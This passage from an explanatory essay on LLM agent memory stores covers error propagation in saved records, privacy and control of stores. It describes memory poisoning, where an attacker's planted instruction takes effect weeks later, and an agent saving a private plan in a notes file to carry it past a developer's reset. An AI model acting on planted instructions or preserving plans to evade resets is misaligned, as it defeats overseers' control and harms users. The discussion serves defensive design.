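Raw records preserve errors as well as successes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a similar answer. This is useful if the stored answer was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may repeat the mistake and save the new wrong answer, making the same mistake more likely next time.

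One study tested three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The first wrote code to answer questions about medical records, the second predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a computer network. Each began with 100 or 180 examples in memory and followed one of four rules about what to add.

| What the agent saved | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
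| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that another model call approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Answers that matched the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing new, clearly so for two of them. Saving only correct answers more than doubled the medical agent's accuracy, but this requires knowing the correct answer, which a working agent usually doesn't. Having a model approve what to save instead worked fairly well for medical records but poorly for driving, where the agent would have done better adding nothing.

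Some correct answers also made bad examples because they came from tasks that resembled the new one only on the surface. In the 2026 version of the paper, Xiong and colleagues suggest judging each record by how well the agent does when it uses that record. If the agent keeps failing on those tasks, the system can delete the record.

### What returns along with the memory

External memory that restores an agent's abilities also restores its persistent state, so it can defeat part of the reset's purpose. Most of the cost savings remain, because the agent reads a few entries instead of the whole history, but the privacy benefit is lost if those entries contain the same personal details. If the agent has saved a wrong guess as a fact, clearing a confused conversation won't remove it from memory. And if developers reset an agent to stop it pursuing a plan across tasks, it can still save the plan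 in a notes file, where a single sentence may be enough to record the goal.

Ding and colleagues explain that if an agent forgets everything after each task, its developers can keep it safe mostly by checking that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. If the agent has a memory store, an attacker can plant an instruction in one ordinary session that may take effect weeks later, and checking the current user's message will not reveal it.

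Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks expose it to a web page containing a malicious instruction. If the agent resets completely after each task, about 1% of its tasks are at risk. If it instead saves every such instruction and never removes any, the chance that its store contains at least one after 100 tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and every later task that retrieves one is at risk. If many agents share the store, a single malicious instruction can reach them all.

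The argument for stores is that people can control them. They can read a text file, limit its size, and set entries to expire or delete them. They can also test what an entry does by removing it and running the agent again, which is much harder with knowledge spread across a model's weights. When Zhang and colleagues removed one saved procedure from a shopping agent's store, the agent succeeded more often, because the procedure had been making it click through page after page of results instead of buying something.

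This control helps only if people use it, and stores soon grow too large to read casually. The medical agent that saved everything ended with 2,411 records. Harmful entries can also look harmless, since "Skip the slow tests" may be good advice for one project and dangerous for the next. Ding and colleagues propose the demanding standard that, when something goes wrong, developers should be able to identify the entry that caused it, stop the agent from using it, and reverse everything derived from it. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers had focused more on collecting and retrieving state than on controlling or undoing it.

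Developers can restrict what a store accepts. A form with fixed fields, such as a list of features marked as passing or failing, leaves little room for a planted instruction or a private plan. But it also excludes anything its designer didn't foresee, as HippoRAG's store excluded the number of times an agent had scrolled. A store that lets an agent write more freely can restore more, including planted instructions and private plans.

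Safety and performance both seem to be reasons to prevent agents from editing their own memories. DeChant recommended this restriction, and Zhang and colleagues got better results when the model could not rewrite its notes. An original record that only people can alter is easier to audit and, on this evidence, more useful to the agent. But it also keeps private details and planted text word for word, so someone must still be able to delete them.

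### What was never written down

External memory can restore only information that was saved to it. An agent may not have noticed that a detail was important, or the harness may have discarded the agent's reasoning before the conclusion was saved. A complete log, like the one Anthropic's hosted service keeps, reduces this problem, but it will not contain a decision that two colleagues made over the phone.

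Some of what an agent could learn may also be hard to put into words. Even with the expert rule sheet, Qwen2.5-7B failed 17 of its 60 attempts in ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues found that the right action in those cases depended on details such as which cupboards were open and what the agent was holding, and no short set of rules could cover every combination. Training the same model by trial and error, which changed its weights, raised its success rate to 86.7%.
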